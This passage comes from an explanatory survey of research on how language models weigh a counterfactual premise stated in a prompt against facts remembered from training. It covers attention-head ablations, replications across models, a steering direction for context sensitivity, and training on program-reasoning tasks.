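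Hiding r lowered the accuracy of strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, by 25 to 40%. Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small Qwen 2.5 models on simple programs with if-else conditions. They trained some to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right set of possible answers.

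| Test programs | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer, with more nested conditions | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| "While" loops, absent from training | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Reinforcement carried over better to every new kind of program and to word problems in mathematics, where imitation did not help. Imitation improved results on two of the three new kinds of program, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that it was useless outside its training set. The score of 8.1% on loops is still poor. When o4-mini graded the models' written reasoning, the reinforced models usually planned the right steps, inferring the hidden number before changing x, but made mistakes carrying them out.

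The comparison suggests that the training method matters as much as the training data. Yamin and colleagues' fine-tuned model learned a shortcut from counterfactual examples, and the Qwen models trained by imitation relied on habits such as assuming a value for the hidden number. Nobody has yet shown that rewarding a model for correct answers about programs makes it better at accepting a reversed relationship, such as rain stunting wheat.

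### Recalling competes with copying

When a prompt contradicts a stored fact, researchers can trace how the two possible answers gain and lose ground inside the model. A transformer processes text in layers, and each component in a layer adds numbers to a running total that determines the score of every possible next word. A component's contribution to the contest between two words is therefore roughly

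D = (what it adds to the stated word's score) − (what it adds to the remembered word's score).

A positive D favours the prompt and a negative D favours memory.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete with "Google" or "Apple". GPT-2 small gave the word stated in the prompt 96% of the time. Pythia 6.9B, a larger open model, gave the word remembered from training in 30% of cases. Several attention heads in GPT-2's later layers strongly raised the score of "Google". Two others attended to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple".

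To test this, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the stated word by five. This changed two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values and raised the share of prompts in which it gave the remembered word from 4% to about 50%. Changing three values in Pythia had a similar effect.

In a related experiment, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, then asked for that country's capital. Because Pythia's training text is public, they could count how often each country appeared in it. The models gave the real capital more often when the country appeared frequently in their training text, and larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied more on memory.

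These results seem to conflict with Li, Yu and Ettinger's finding that models with a stronger prior were better at accepting that cats might have liked vegetables. But their prompts presented the premise as a supposition, whereas the claim about London reads like a mistake, and a model that answers "Warsaw" could be correcting it.

Yu and colleagues found one attention head in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that promoted the capital the model remembered from training. When they reversed and slightly weakened the head's output, the model gave the city stated in the prompt 88% of the time and the remembered capital 4% of the time. Getting the model to favour the remembered capital was harder, and the method did not carry over well to other kinds of facts.

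### The same heads in other prompts and a newer model

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the iPhone experiment in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. Even without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was the true fact in only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts. In the rest, GPT-2 had no strong memory for the statement to overcome. The main results for GPT-2 and Pythia still held after they removed such prompts.

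The results depended heavily on the wording. When Dotsinski and colleagues asked "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence, GPT-2 gave the remembered answer about half the time, with no change to its attention. Much of the original 96% therefore came from GPT-2 finishing a repeated sentence the same way. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" made GPT-2 repeat the false statement slightly more often, so it was hardly responding to the instruction's meaning.

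Boosting the two heads had much less effect on most subjects other than vehicles and electronics. Those two subjects made up over half of the original prompts, and many product names, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", contain the answer. The researchers found no small group of heads that controlled the outcome in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Their best changes raised the share of remembered answers from 15% to 22%. Llama may use more components for this task, or their method may have missed the relevant ones.

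### One direction that shifts the balance

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single control instead of individual heads. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow an instruction either to use a false statement in the prompt or to ignore it. They then compared the model's internal state under the two instructions and learned one direction, u, that separated them. If h is the list of numbers in the running total after layer 16, they replaced it with

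h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

where u has length 1. This removes whatever h already contained along the direction u and puts a chosen amount, c, in its place. Setting c to 6 made the model favour the prompt, and setting it to −6 made it favour memory.

With no instruction in the prompt, this change produced the right answer in both settings for 83% of items, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same direction also worked in the version of Llama that had not learned the task, scoring 73% and outperforming written instructions. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B had similar controls, though the researchers had to find a separate direction for each. These results are better evidence of a general mechanism than those for single heads, because the direction existed before the fine-tuning that revealed it.

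### Why preferring the stated fact is not enough

A model that relies on the prompt instead of its memory can answer "London" by copying it. Minder and colleagues found that both fine-tuning and their control worked better when the prompt contained the answer. For example, a model could copy the answer to (5 + 1)/2 from a prompt stating that (5 + 1)/2 = 7. If the prompt stated only that 5 + 1 = 8, the model had to divide 8 by 2 to get 4, and it did worse.

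The model can't copy the word "smaller" from the passage about Orrin's clay because it doesn't appear there, so the model has to use facts from memory to infer the harvest from the soil. Setting a control to favour the prompt as strongly as possible might help the model answer according to the premise but make it worse at retrieving those facts.

Testers could check this by applying Minder and colleagues' control to the Orrin prompts. If turning it towards the prompt made the model more likely to answer "smaller" after the declaration that rain stunts wheat, but no more likely to work out that a glass roof would help, the control would be improving only the use of stated answers. Testers should also include the irrelevant sentence about rusting iron, because the answer there should remain "bigger" at every setting.

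### What changes with size

Xun repeated the main comparison with a model of 0.93 billion parameters, about 36 times larger than the first. Adding observations still led to more sign errors. The model that read both kinds of record got the sign wrong in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave usable answers, compared with 3 of 50 for the model that read only interventions. But the interventions-only model got just 14 signs right, down from 41 at the smaller size, because most of its predictions were nearly flat. The larger model's errors were also mostly in different worlds. It got the sign wrong in 6 of the 17 worlds where the small model had done so, about as many as expected by chance.

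So the general tendency persisted at the larger size, but the details changed. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B showed the same competition between recall and copying, but without the same concentration in particular heads. Even 8 billion parameters is small by the standards of late 2026, and most of the models whose internals these researchers examined had not been trained to follow instructions. The experiments on small models show that a particular cause can produce a particular failure, but only someone with access to a commercial model's weights and training data can directly test whether it does so in that model.
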